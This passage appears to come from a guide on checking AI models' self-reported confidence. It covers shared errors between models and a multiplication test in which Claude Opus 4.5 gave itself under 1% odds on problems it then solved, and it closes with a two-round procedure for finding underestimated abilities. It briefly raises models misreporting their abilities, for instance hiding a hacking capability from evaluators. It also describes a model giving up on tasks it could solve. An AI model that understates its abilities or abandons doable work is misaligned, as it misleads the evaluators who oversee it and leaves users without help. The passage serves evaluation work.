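When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, and each model's own samples usually agreed closely. Checking for disagreement between the models would miss all of these shared errors. The counts are small, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. Some shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, which could explain why all four models chose a wrong answer on six questions.

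A second model from a different company is still worth using because it catches errors that the two don't share. But the answers they agree on still need random checks. In the example, the two models would agree on 779 confident answers, and about 2.6% of those would be wrong.

### Abilities that a system underestimates

GLM-5's underestimate of its programming ability showed that low confidence can be as misleading as high confidence. In a more extreme case, from informal tests in 2026, a model gave itself less than a 1% chance of solving problems that it went on to solve.

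An independent researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 twelve multiplication problems, with numbers 3 to 14 digits long, and allowed no code or calculator. The model had to state its confidence on each problem before solving it. The table shows the results with a plain prompt.

| Digits in each number | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | Right |
| 4 | 75% | Right |
| 5 | 40% | Right |
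| 6 | 15% | Right |
| 7 | 3% | Gave up |
| 8 to 14 | Under 0.5% | Gave up |

The researcher then added encouragement to the prompt and told the model to attempt every problem fully and to solve each by two methods until the results matched. With this prompt, the model solved all twelve problems, though its confidence in the six longest was still below 1%.

Changing the prompt could also change the estimate. The model gave a 0.1% chance of correctly multiplying two 9-digit numbers when it only had to state its confidence, but between 15% and 25% when the prompt told it to then prove it.

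The researcher tested only one problem of each length, running each prompt four times, discarding one run as an outlier and averaging the other three. Four successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, but a rate of 1% would produce that result only about once in 100 million sets of four attempts. The tests therefore show that the model badly underestimated its chance of success on these problems, but there were too few trials to determine what that chance was.

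The evidence for other models is weaker. The researcher reported similar underestimates for GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, by a factor of more than a thousand on the longest problems. However, the lowest confidences listed for them with the plain prompt were 53% and 30%, and their actual accuracy can't be a thousand times higher than that. Both models also produced some long answers instantly, and the researcher couldn't rule out hidden use of code.

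Claude's low estimates were also fairly close to its results with the plain prompt, since it gave up on the eight longest problems. The estimates were badly wrong only when the instructions made it continue. Low confidence can also go uncorrected, because if a system declines every task it has low confidence in, nobody finds out that it could have done some of them.

Underestimates matter most when an ability could cause harm, such as breaking into computers, because an evaluator might wrongly conclude that a system lacks that ability. If a system has a reason to misreport what it can do, it isn't safe to rely on its self-reports alone.

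To find underestimated abilities, an evaluator can test the areas at the bottom of the profile in two rounds:

1. Draw about 20 tasks at random from each area, including any that the system would decline.
2. Have the system attempt every task with the usual prompt, and mark the results.
3. Repeat the tasks in a new session, with a prompt that requires full effort and a second method.
4. Record both success rates, with the prompts that produced them.

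For the 50 multiplications in the opening example, the usual prompt would be enough, because about 19 of the 20 answers would be right. For Claude's multiplications, the usual prompt would have shown a success rate of 4 in 12, and only the second round would have revealed the other eight. A user who relies on the usual prompt needs the lower figure, while someone assessing what the system could do needs the higher one.
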